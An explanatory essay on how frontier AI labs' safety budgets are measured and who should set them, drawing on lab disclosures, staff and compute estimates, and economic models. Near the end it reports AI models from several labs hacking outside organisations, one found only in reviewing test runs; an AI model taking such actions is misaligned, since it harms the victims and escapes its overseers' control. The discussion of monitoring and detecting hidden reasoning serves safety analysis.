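# Who should set the safety budget of AI labs: the labs, the market or the law

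## What a safety budget is and who can set it

Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI systems of their time. They use most of their resources to build stronger models and serve customers. A lab's safety budget is the smaller share of its money, staff, computing power ("compute") and time that goes to making those models safe. This work includes testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, training it to refuse such requests, monitoring what it does once people use it, and studying whether it pursues goals its developers never intended.

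Who should set the size of a safety budget is disputed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for government regulation and a broad slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia answered that companies would pace AI safely on their own, while President Trump rejected new rules, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. They were arguing about speed more than spending, but the two overlap because a lab that slows down for safety gives up time for it.

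### Four forms of spending

Staff and compute both cost money, so adding them to the money budget would count the same dollars twice. Both still need separate figures, because a lab short of chips or skilled researchers cannot always buy more. Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

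The economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides compute into three main uses: serving customers, capability research (work meant to make AI systems more powerful) and safety research. All three run on the same chips, so an hour of chip time used for one is unavailable to the others. Staff need to be counted separately because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. Anthropic gives this as a reason compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

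Time is the easiest form of safety spending to overlook because no one is billed for it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked on OpenAI's early assistants, points out in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that each day of delay costs a company revenue if customers would already pay for the model. Anthropic says in its registration statement, which Gan cites, that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of some models so that safety measures could keep up.

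How much a company loses by delaying depends on how much being first matters. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say an early company can gain customers who find it hard to switch, and first pick of scarce hardware, data and talent. They also concede that latecomers sometimes do better because they can learn from the front-runner's research; in those cases, a company loses little by waiting.

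### Why the total matters

Take an invented company, Lab A, which runs 100,000 chips. Half of them serve customers and half do research.

| Use | Chips | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50,000 | none | 50% |
| Capability research | 45,000 | 90% | 45% |
| Safety work | 5,000 | 10% | 5% |

A safety share is the safety budget as a fraction of some total, so readers can't interpret it without knowing the total. Lab A and a critic can truthfully report the lab's safety share as 10 percent and 5 percent if they use different totals.

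The safety share also depends on which total it is measured against. Suppose each of Lab A's chips costs $20,000 a year to run, so that safety compute costs $100 million, and 150 of the lab's 1,000 researchers work on safety, at $1 million each. Lab A then has 15 percent of its research staff on safety, while its safety budget of $250 million is 6.25 percent of its total yearly spending of $4 billion. The same work can therefore count as 5 to 15 percent, depending on the total used.

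Reports of real figures can also be unclear about what a percentage is measured against. Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026, safety received about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and about 12 percent of the compute for research that AI itself carried out, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Ghaffary described this as 6 to 12 percent of the company's "computing resources", which most readers would take to include the chips that serve customers. The same safety research would be a smaller percentage of that larger total.

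### The budget, the alignment tax and safety itself

People often call safety spending an "alignment tax". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and the alignment tax is what a developer gives up to build a safe system instead of an unsafe one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* warns that the word "tax" misleads, because the tax can be developer time, extra compute or lost performance as well as money. The blog post *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and says the researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term. The EA Forum entry traces it to a 2017 piece by Yudkowsky and a 2020 talk by Christiano.

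Leike splits the alignment tax into lost performance, development costs and time to deployment. He measures lost performance by the extra compute needed to recover it. For example, if the aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, the tax is 100 percent.

The tax and the safety budget overlap but are not the same. A model that refuses some harmless requests is worth less to customers, and that loss is part of the tax even if the refusals required no extra chips or staff. Research on how to control models that nobody has built yet is part of the budget but not part of the tax on any present product. Leike draws the same distinction, arguing that the search for a permanent solution to alignment should not count as a cost of today's models, which do not need it.

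The budget can also reduce the alignment tax by funding research that makes safe models cheaper or better. Christiano distinguished reducing the tax from finding ways to pay it. If the tax were zero, according to LessWrong, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned version of a model.

Safety is a different thing again. The budget is what goes in, and a large budget can buy little. Gan's model assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety comes without any dedicated compute, for instance from studying models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Under those assumptions, if Lab A doubled its safety chips from 5,000 to 10,000, it would learn only about a fifth more each month:

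½ × (√2 − 1) ≈ 0.21

Gan assumed the curve, and nobody has measured the real one. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments are unclear. A lab can also spend heavily on the wrong problem, or become safer with almost no staff or chips by dropping a dangerous project.

### What counts as safety work

Much of a lab's work makes a model both safer and more useful, so the definition needs a test. A workable one is whether the lab would still do the work if the system could harm nobody. If it would, the work is ordinary product development. The test depends on harm, not on the lab's motives, so work that a lab does only because customers fear harm still counts as safety.

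Training a model to follow instructions is the hardest case to classify. After its first training, a language model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, people write sample answers and rank the model's attempts, and the lab trains the model on both. This brings the model closer to what users intend, so it is alignment work in a plain sense, but it also makes the model easier to sell. Leike reports that people preferred answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those from the untuned GPT-3, with 175 billion. His rough guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost. A lab that counted all of this as safety would have a sizeable safety budget made up of work it would have done anyway for commercial reasons. Under the test, most of this work doesn't count toward the budget, though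 training the model to refuse help with a weapon does.

Some work advances safety and capability equally, so a lab needs a convention for counting it. Anthropic counted the compute for such work as capability, which is why it calls its figures conservative. If 2,000 of Lab A's capability chips did such work, counting them as safety instead would raise its safety share from 10 to 14 percent of research compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) offer a way to separate safety work from capability work and want labs to log every workload, because labs will have reason to misclassify work once a rule depends on the classification.

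Only part of what a lab spends to prevent theft of its model counts as safety spending. Askell and colleagues treat safety (the system works as intended) and security (nobody attacks, hijacks or misuses it) as separate parts of responsible development. A lab would protect even a harmless model, because a stolen model is a lost asset. Suppose Lab A would spend $25 million a year to guard its trade secrets but spends $40 million because a thief could turn the model against the public. The extra $15 million is safety spending. However, the lab's accounts show only the $40 million, and the $25 million is a guess about what it would have spent otherwise.

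In the third case, Lab A postpones a training run on 20,000 chips by six weeks so that its staff can finish safety tests on the previous model. The delay counts toward the safety budget because the lab would not have waited if the system were harmless. If the new model would have brought in an extra $20 million a week, the delay costs $120 million in revenue, less whatever the chips earn in the meantime. That is more than the lab's safety compute costs in a year. A six-week delay caused by a late chip delivery would not count, even though it would cost the same.

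Such a delay may not show up in compute figures at all. Using 20,000 chips for six weeks is equivalent to using about 2,300 for a full year. If Lab A moves those chips to safety work, its safety share for the year rises from 5 to 7.3 percent of all compute. If it rents them to customers, that share stays at 5 percent, while its safety share of research compute rises from 10 to about 10.5 percent because total research compute has shrunk.

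### Who can set the budget

The simplest arrangement is to let the lab decide. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. No law required this. The pledge was a share of a fixed total, so it didn't cover chips OpenAI acquired later. A lab may also have motives other than profit. Askell and colleagues assume in their analysis that companies seek only profit, but they call this a worst case and find it implausible, because the people who run and work for companies care what their products do.

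The market sets the budget when customers or investors make safety a condition of buying or investing. Suppose a hospital chain will not buy Lab A's model until the lab has tested it for dangerous medical advice, and the lab spends $5 million on the tests to win the contract. The lab spends that money because of the hospital chain's demand, even though the chain never names a sum. This works only to the extent that buyers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and Askell and colleagues doubt that they can. Passengers cannot judge aviation software, and a large neural network is at least as hard to inspect.

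Outside rules take all or part of the decision away from the labs and the market. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that labs give a minimum share of their compute to safety research. This is an input rule, which sets what a lab must spend. An outcome rule would instead require the lab to show that its system is safe enough and let the lab decide how much to spend.

The lab, the market and the law can all influence the safety budget at once, and the highest requirement sets the budget. If Lab A would choose 5,000 safety chips by itself, needs 6,000 to meet its customers' demands and is required by law to run 8,000, it will run 8,000. A law that required only 4,000 would have no effect, because the lab would already run 6,000 for its customers.

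Externalities are the reason to look beyond the lab and its customers. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians, who had no say in the purchase, as well as the driver who chose the car. Buyers may pay more for better brakes, but only for as much safety as they want.

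Suppose Lab A could cut the chance of a certain accident from 10 to 5 percent by running another 1,500 safety chips for a year, at a cost of $30 million. The accident would do $1 billion of damage, all of it to people who are neither customers nor owners of the lab. The work would prevent $50 million of expected harm, for a net gain to society of $20 million. But Lab A would bear the full cost and get none of the benefit, so it won't do the work if it considers only its own finances.

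Liability law, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it, changes that calculation. Askell and colleagues list it beside market forces and regulation as a source of pressure on companies. The lab still chooses its own safety budget, but its choice depends on how much of the damage it expects to pay for. If Lab A expected to pay for all of it, spending the $30 million would save it $50 million, so it would spend the money. If it expected to pay for only two fifths, it would save only $20 million, so it would not spend the money.

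Even a perfect price on harm would leave out some of the value of safety research, because others can copy the results. This knowledge is a public good, since one lab can use it without leaving less for the rest, and nobody can easily be excluded once it is published. Suppose a $30 million project would find a way to detect when a model hides its reasoning, and the method would save each of five labs $10 million. The labs would save $50 million in total, but none of them would spend $30 million alone to save $10 million. If they split the cost, each would pay $6 million and end up $4 million better off.

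Leike argues that labs should share progress in alignment freely, since everyone benefits from it. But sharing also removes the commercial edge that might have repaid the lab that did the work. This problem applies only to safety work that produces knowledge. When a lab monitors its own models or holds back a release, its rivals gain no method to copy.

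## How much labs spend on safety and how much would be right

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus gives no figure for what the company has spent on safety research. Outsiders have to estimate the labs' safety budgets from online staff profiles, one week of compute data that Anthropic released, and what the labs publish. None of these comes close to a full account, and each uses a different total.

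### Staff

Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, estimated in March 2026 that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI worked on safety, or about 3.4 percent. Of those 373 people, 119 were at Anthropic. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist had requested the estimate when the labs would not say how many people they employ on safety, according to the column, which Mint republished.

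The count probably includes some people it shouldn't and misses some it should include. Glass.ai looked at people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws. It also counted security staff, although a lab would do much of its security work even for a harmless model. But a web search misses anyone whose public profile doesn't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but none of them offered a better number. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams.

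If Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff, the true share would still be under 7 percent. Safety staff would make up a larger share of research staff, because the 11,000 includes all employees, not just researchers. Headcount is also a poor measure of what the work achieves. The columnist mentions that one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, the 84-page set of moral guidelines for its model Claude, and that roughly a dozen people at DeepMind, a company of about 4,000, did most of its Nobel-winning work on protein folding.

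### Compute

Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety work. The figure covers the week of 13 to 20 July and includes alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

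News accounts disagree about what the other figure, 12 percent, measures. The Business Times, Infobae and The Indian Express report that it is safety's share of AI-driven research. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research made up 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute, which would measure automation, not safety. The first version has more support and fits Ghaffary's range of 6 to 12 percent "depending on the type of research".

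If the first version is right, safety had a smaller share of the research that people led. For example, if AI-driven research used a quarter of all research compute, safety's 12 percent share of that quarter would account for 3 of the 6 percentage points. The other 3 would come from the remaining three quarters, where safety's share would be 4 percent.

A single week is a small sample. Safety's share would have been lower during a large training run and higher between runs. Labs also move compute between uses during the year, as OpenAI did in 2026. Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety and what counted as capability, though it plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor measures of this kind. Compute also understates safety work that depends more on people than on chips.

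Anthropic's spending gives a rough dollar figure for that percentage. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. Six percent of that amount is about $360 million for the half year, or 4 percent of the whole compute bill. This assumes that the July week was typical and that "internal use" means research, and neither is certain. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of delays.

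A small share can still be a lot of money at a company that grows this fast. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Even if half of the 2023 compute had gone to safety, that would have been about $217 million, less than the estimate for the first six months of 2026. So a critic who says that safety's share is small and a lab that says its safety spending has never been larger may both be right.

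### Publications

A third approach is to look at what the labs publish. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publication index. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve to safety's share of each company's publications over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

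Finke's choice of sources may explain the fall at Anthropic. A commenter on Finke's post pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety papers appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. Finke agreed that the study needed a second version. The three companies' margins of error also overlap, or nearly do.

Another commenter objected that labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models stronger, while many do publish safety work, so publications overstate safety's share of the research on those models. A better search could not fix this. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models, which causes an error in the other direction by making safety's share look smaller. A change in safety's share of publications can reflect a change in a lab's research or only in what it publishes. Finke suggests that the second may explain the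 change at Anthropic, whose product teams may simply have become more vocal.

Better numbers would have to come from the labs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and whether that speeds up capabilities more than safety. One is the capital share of research spending, the part that goes to things like chips rather than people. As that share grows, a headcount such as Glass.ai's will miss more of the safety budget.

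### Where spending should stop

None of these figures shows whether labs spend too little. To judge that, someone has to compare the cost of more safety work with the harm it would prevent.

The standard rule in economics is to keep spending on safety until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm. Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do, so a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion counts as $10 million.

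The rule applies to the last dollar spent, not the average dollar. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on safety and prevents $500 million of expected harm. If the last $20 million prevented only $5 million of that harm, the lab should have stopped at $80 million, even though the budget as a whole prevented more harm than it cost. If instead another $20 million would prevent a further $30 million of harm, the lab should spend more.

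An invented example shows how much the answer depends on whose losses count. Lab B is much larger than Lab A, and it is about to build a system that could cause a catastrophe. If it spends nothing on safety, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. Spending lowers the risk along this curve, where s is the total safety budget for the project in billions of dollars:

risk = 10% × e^(−0.1s)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Under the formula, each extra $1 billion removes roughly a tenth of the remaining risk, and about $6.9 billion cuts the risk in half. The first billions therefore reduce risk much more than later ones.

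A catastrophe would cost Lab B's owners $1 trillion, close to the $965 billion that The Indian Express gives as Anthropic's estimated valuation in May 2026. It would cost the world $100 trillion, or roughly a year of global economic output. Lab B counts only its own loss when it sets its safety budget, while a planner setting the budget in its place would count everyone's.

Both of them follow the same rule. Another $1 billion removes about a tenth of the remaining risk, so it also removes about a tenth of the remaining expected harm. It pays for itself as long as that tenth is worth more than $1 billion, which means that spending should stop when $10 billion of expected harm is left. For Lab B, $10 billion is 1 percent of $1 trillion, so it stops when the risk is down to 1 percent. For the planner, $10 billion is 0.01 percent of $100 trillion, so the planner stops at a risk of 0.01 percent.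 The curve then gives the budgets:

Lab B: s = 10 × ln(10% ÷ 1%) = 10 × ln(10) ≈ 23

Planner: s = 10 × ln(10% ÷ 0.01%) = 10 × ln(1,000) ≈ 69

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses the exponential in the curve. Lab B spends about $23 billion and the planner about $69 billion.

| Safety budget | Risk of catastrophe | What the next $1 billion saves Lab B | What the next $1 billion saves the world |
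|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $9.5 billion | $950 billion |
| $10 billion | 3.7% | $3.5 billion | $350 billion |
| $23 billion | 1% | $0.95 billion | $95 billion |
| $46 billion | 0.1% | $0.1 billion | $9.6 billion |
| $69 billion | 0.01% | $0.01 billion | $0.96 billion |

In this example, Lab B spends $23 billion and cuts the risk by 90% purely out of self-interest. It stops there because the next $1 billion would save its owners slightly less than $1 billion, even though it would save the world $95 billion. At that point the world still faces an expected loss of $1 trillion. The planner spends $46 billion more, which reduces the expected loss to $10 billion.

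The planner counts a hundred times as much harm as Lab B but spends only three times as much. On this curve, every tenfold increase in harm adds $23 billion to the right budget. People who accept the curve but disagree by a factor of ten about how bad a catastrophe would be therefore disagree by a much smaller factor about what to spend.

Even the budget Lab B would choose for itself could be hard to pay for. Anthropic ended 2025 with about $20 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Indian Express. The planner's $69 billion is more than Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was about $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A lab might be unable to raise the money for a safety budget even if it agrees that the spending would be worthwhile for society.

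### Jones's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to a whole economy. He asks what share of GDP a society should give up to make human extinction from AI less likely. He starts with the value that US agencies place on an average American life, about $10 million, when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's GDP per person of about $85,000.

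Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of around 0.3 percent. He uses the comparison to show that societies do make large sacrifices against mortality risks of this size, but he doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption now and spending that lowers the risk. The extinction risk comes once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the main case. If the person survives, life goes on and has the value that governments give it. The risk falls with spending x as follows:

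δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and α is how well the money works. The second half of the formula has the same shape as Lab B's curve. The first half is a floor, which Lab B's curve lacks: some of the risk remains however much anyone spends.

In his main case, Jones assumes that the risk is 1 percent, that money can remove half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He sets the value of future generations at zero. The 1 percent is low compared with AI researchers' estimates. In a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 of them, the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

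With these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Main case | With a lower value | With a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 8.3% of GDP (risk 0.5%) | 23.2% of GDP (risk 2%) |
| Part of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 5.9% of GDP (20%) | 20.8% of GDP (80%) |
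| Removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 7.2% of GDP (20%) | 12.5% of GDP (80%) |
| Value of a life | $10 million | 8.3% of GDP ($5 million) | 20.2% of GDP ($15 million) |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 16.9% of GDP (5 years) | 10.2% of GDP (20 years) |

These results depend more on the high value placed on life than on optimism about safety work. In the main case, society spends more than one and a half years of GDP in total, and the risk of extinction falls only from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. That is a poor return by most standards, but the spending is worthwhile in the model because each person's remaining life is worth many times a year's income.

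In the row on effectiveness, the best budget is smaller than in the main case whether safety spending is less effective or more effective. There is less reason to buy safety if the spending works badly, and society can get most of the available safety for less if it works very well. Learning that safety research is more productive than people had thought could therefore be a reason to spend either more or less on it.

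Jones also calculates when society should spend nothing on safety. He multiplies three numbers: the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the result is below 1, the best budget is zero. In the main case, the result is ½ × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It would fall below 1 if the spending were one-fifth as effective, or if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

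Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk, for example, ranged from 0 to 2 percent. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in 33 percent of the runs and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of them. When he let the risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the proportion of runs with no spending fell to 13 percent.

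One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year. By You's figures, Anthropic's total compute spending was running at a rate of close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If Jones is even roughly right, current safety spending is far too low, and no lab could make up the difference alone. Jones is considering what society as a whole should spend, and he doesn't say how it should raise the money.

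Jones's main results give no weight to people who don't exist yet, although many people suspect that results like these depend on giving them enormous weight. When he adds one future generation as large as the present one, the best budget almost doubles, to 29.5 percent of GDP. Similarly, Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general. They think a democracy should not rely on an argument from the distant future, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

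### Nobody knows the curve

Both calculations depend on how quickly risk falls as safety spending rises, and nobody has measured that curve. On Lab B's curve, halving the risk takes $6.9 billion. In Jones's main case, halving just the removable part takes a full year of GDP, about $29 trillion. The two curves have the same basic shape, but the spending needed for a halving differs by a factor of about four thousand. No existing data rule out either curve.

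Lab B's budget changes a great deal if the curve is wrong. If safety spending works half as well as Lab B thought, Lab B should spend $32 billion instead of $23 billion, and the planner $124 billion instead of $69 billion, because each needs more money to reduce the risk. If spending works only a tenth as well, the first dollar saves Lab B just one dollar, so Lab B has no reason to spend anything, while the planner should spend about $460 billion. Pessimism about safety research could therefore support a budget of zero or a very large one, depending on whose losses count.

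There could also be a level below which spending cannot reduce the risk, as in Jones's model. If money can remove only half of Lab B's 10 percent risk, the planner would spend about $62 billion and still be left with a risk of just over 5 percent, an expected loss of $5 trillion. At that point the size of the safety budget matters less than whether Lab B should build the system at all. Jones does not address that choice, because he assumes that AI will be developed and asks only how much to spend on making it safer.

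Some people think the curve is flat. One commenter on Finke's post argued that nothing the labs do in the name of safety could prevent human extinction, and that the world would be slightly safer if they had no safety teams, because it would be easier to get the labs shut down. The commenter offered no evidence for this, but a model that takes the curve as given can't be used to refute it. If the claim were true, the right amount of money to spend on safety would be zero, and only stopping or slowing the work would help.

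In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York pointed to the "huge uncertainty" about the inputs to Jones's model. He still praised Jones for trying, arguing that economists shouldn't abandon important problems just because data are missing. Jones said in an interview with Gilson (2026) that he could not name the exact right number.

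A lab shouldn't keep its safety spending low just because no one has measured the curve. Suppose the planner thinks safety money is equally likely to work as well as Lab B first thought or only a tenth as well. The best budget is $69 billion in the good case and $460 billion in the bad one, for an average of about $265 billion. But a planner who has to choose before knowing which case is true should spend about $390 billion, because wasting some money in the good case is better than leaving a large chance of catastrophe in the bad one. Lab B, counting only its own losses, should spend about $21 billion under the same uncertainty, almost as much as if it were sure of the good case.

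This is also a reason to be careful with Jones's average of 8.1 percent. He worked out the best budget for each set of values as though society knew them, then averaged the results. The best budget for a society that has to decide without knowing the values could be higher or lower.

### Whether labs could use the money

A second objection is that a lab may run out of good projects and qualified people long before it has spent the amount the formula gives. At $1 million a year for each researcher, the cost assumed for Lab A, Lab B's $23 billion would pay for 23,000 researchers for a year. That is twice the total staff of the four labs in the Glass.ai count, and more than 60 times the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai found. New researchers also need experienced ones to train them. If safety staff doubled every year, it would take almost six years to reach 23,000.

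Neither curve accounts for this. In Jones's model, a dollar buys as much safety when society spends 16 percent of GDP at once as when it builds up to that level slowly. But a lab trying to expand its safety work tenfold in a year would probably hire weaker people and fund weaker ideas, so the return on its money would fall faster than the curve shows. Proposals to reserve a quarter or a third of compute for safety have the same problem, because they would at least quadruple the share Anthropic reported, if both shares are measured against the same total.

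Labs can buy chips more easily than they can hire experienced researchers, and AI agents can now use those chips to do research. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine copies of Claude worked on an open-ended safety problem, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. After 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute, they had closed 97 percent of the performance gap that the task measured, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week.

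That result came from one task, which Anthropic chose, and the agents could see a score of how well they were doing. If the result held for safety research in general, a shortage of people would matter much less, but much of safety research has no such score. It is hard to say, for example, how close anyone is to knowing whether a model hides its intentions. Lab B's $23 billion would pay for more than a million such projects at $18,000 each, but nobody has a list of a million safety questions that agents could answer and people could check.

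Time is the only part of a safety budget that a lab can always expand. A lab that has run out of good ways to spend money can still postpone a training run until its existing researchers catch up. Lab A's six-week delay required no new staff, though it cost the lab up to $120 million in revenue. How much a delay helps depends on what rivals do in the meantime.

Because useful safety projects are limited, outside pressure on a lab's budget helps only if some remain unfunded at the point where the lab would stop by itself. Suppose Lab B could find only $15 billion worth of useful safety work. It would fund all of it, because it is willing to spend up to $23 billion, and the planner would do the same. The risk would be 2.2 percent in both cases. If there were $40 billion worth of useful work, Lab B would still stop at $23 billion, while the planner would spend the full $40 billion and cut the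 risk from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent.

The limited evidence suggests that safety teams could use more resources than they have. Anthropic has warned investors that safety research competes with model development for compute and researchers, which would make little sense if its safety teams already had all they could use. Finke adds that safety researchers at DeepMind, some of them personal acquaintances, seem to have more trouble than others getting resources or permission to publish. This is hearsay from a few people at one company, but one would expect the opposite if safety teams had more money than useful work to spend it on.

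## When a lab sets its own budget

Labs mostly decide for themselves how much to spend on safety. The case for leaving it that way rests on four premises:

1. The lab knows its own systems better than anyone else does.
2. Its leaders want more safety than customers and investors will pay for.
3. It can afford to act on that wish.
4. Rivals will copy it, so its choice makes their systems safer too.

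Lab B stopped at $23 billion because it counted only its owners' loss of $1 trillion. If its leaders cared enough to count a tenth of the world's loss, or $10 trillion, they would spend $46 billion, halfway from $23 billion to the planner's $69 billion. But even a lab with generous leaders cannot protect anyone from a rival that spends nothing, so the argument also depends on rivals copying that lab.

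### Who knows the systems best

A lab can see how its unreleased models behave, but outsiders can't unless the lab gives them access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He says outsiders struggle to tell how fast AI is advancing because most of the research happens inside the labs.

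METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff.

One of METR's measures was an index that Anthropic compiles from benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. METR is confident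 that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

The estimate is very uncertain, and METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other labs' models. The index may also exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that its latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

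If the pace of progress has doubled, a safety team of fixed size has half as long to study each advance. Lab A would have to double its safety staff and chips to do as much work per advance as before, unless AI sped up its safety research too. The much larger safety budget would pay for no more scrutiny of each advance than before.

A lab that has the data may still misinterpret it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the survey results gave little information about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

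Anthropic's August report raised a question of candour. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a factor above 2 plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

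In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

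A lab may not be the first to know what its systems have done. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected an intrusion a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. Anthropic learned that Claude had hacked three organisations when it reviewed 141,000 past test runs. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May and that Google disclosed this in September, only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

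Labs know more than outsiders largely because they control who gets access. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to form its own judgement. A lab's knowledge is therefore a better reason to base decisions on its data than to let it decide alone.

### What its leaders want

Nobody can directly observe how much a lab's leaders care about safety, so outsiders have to judge this by what the leaders promise and what they give up.

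The best-known promise is the 20 percent compute pledge OpenAI made in July 2023, when it set up a team to work on aligning superintelligence. Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never delivered the promised compute. Leike also said the company had not kept its pledge, which Altman reaffirmed in August 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

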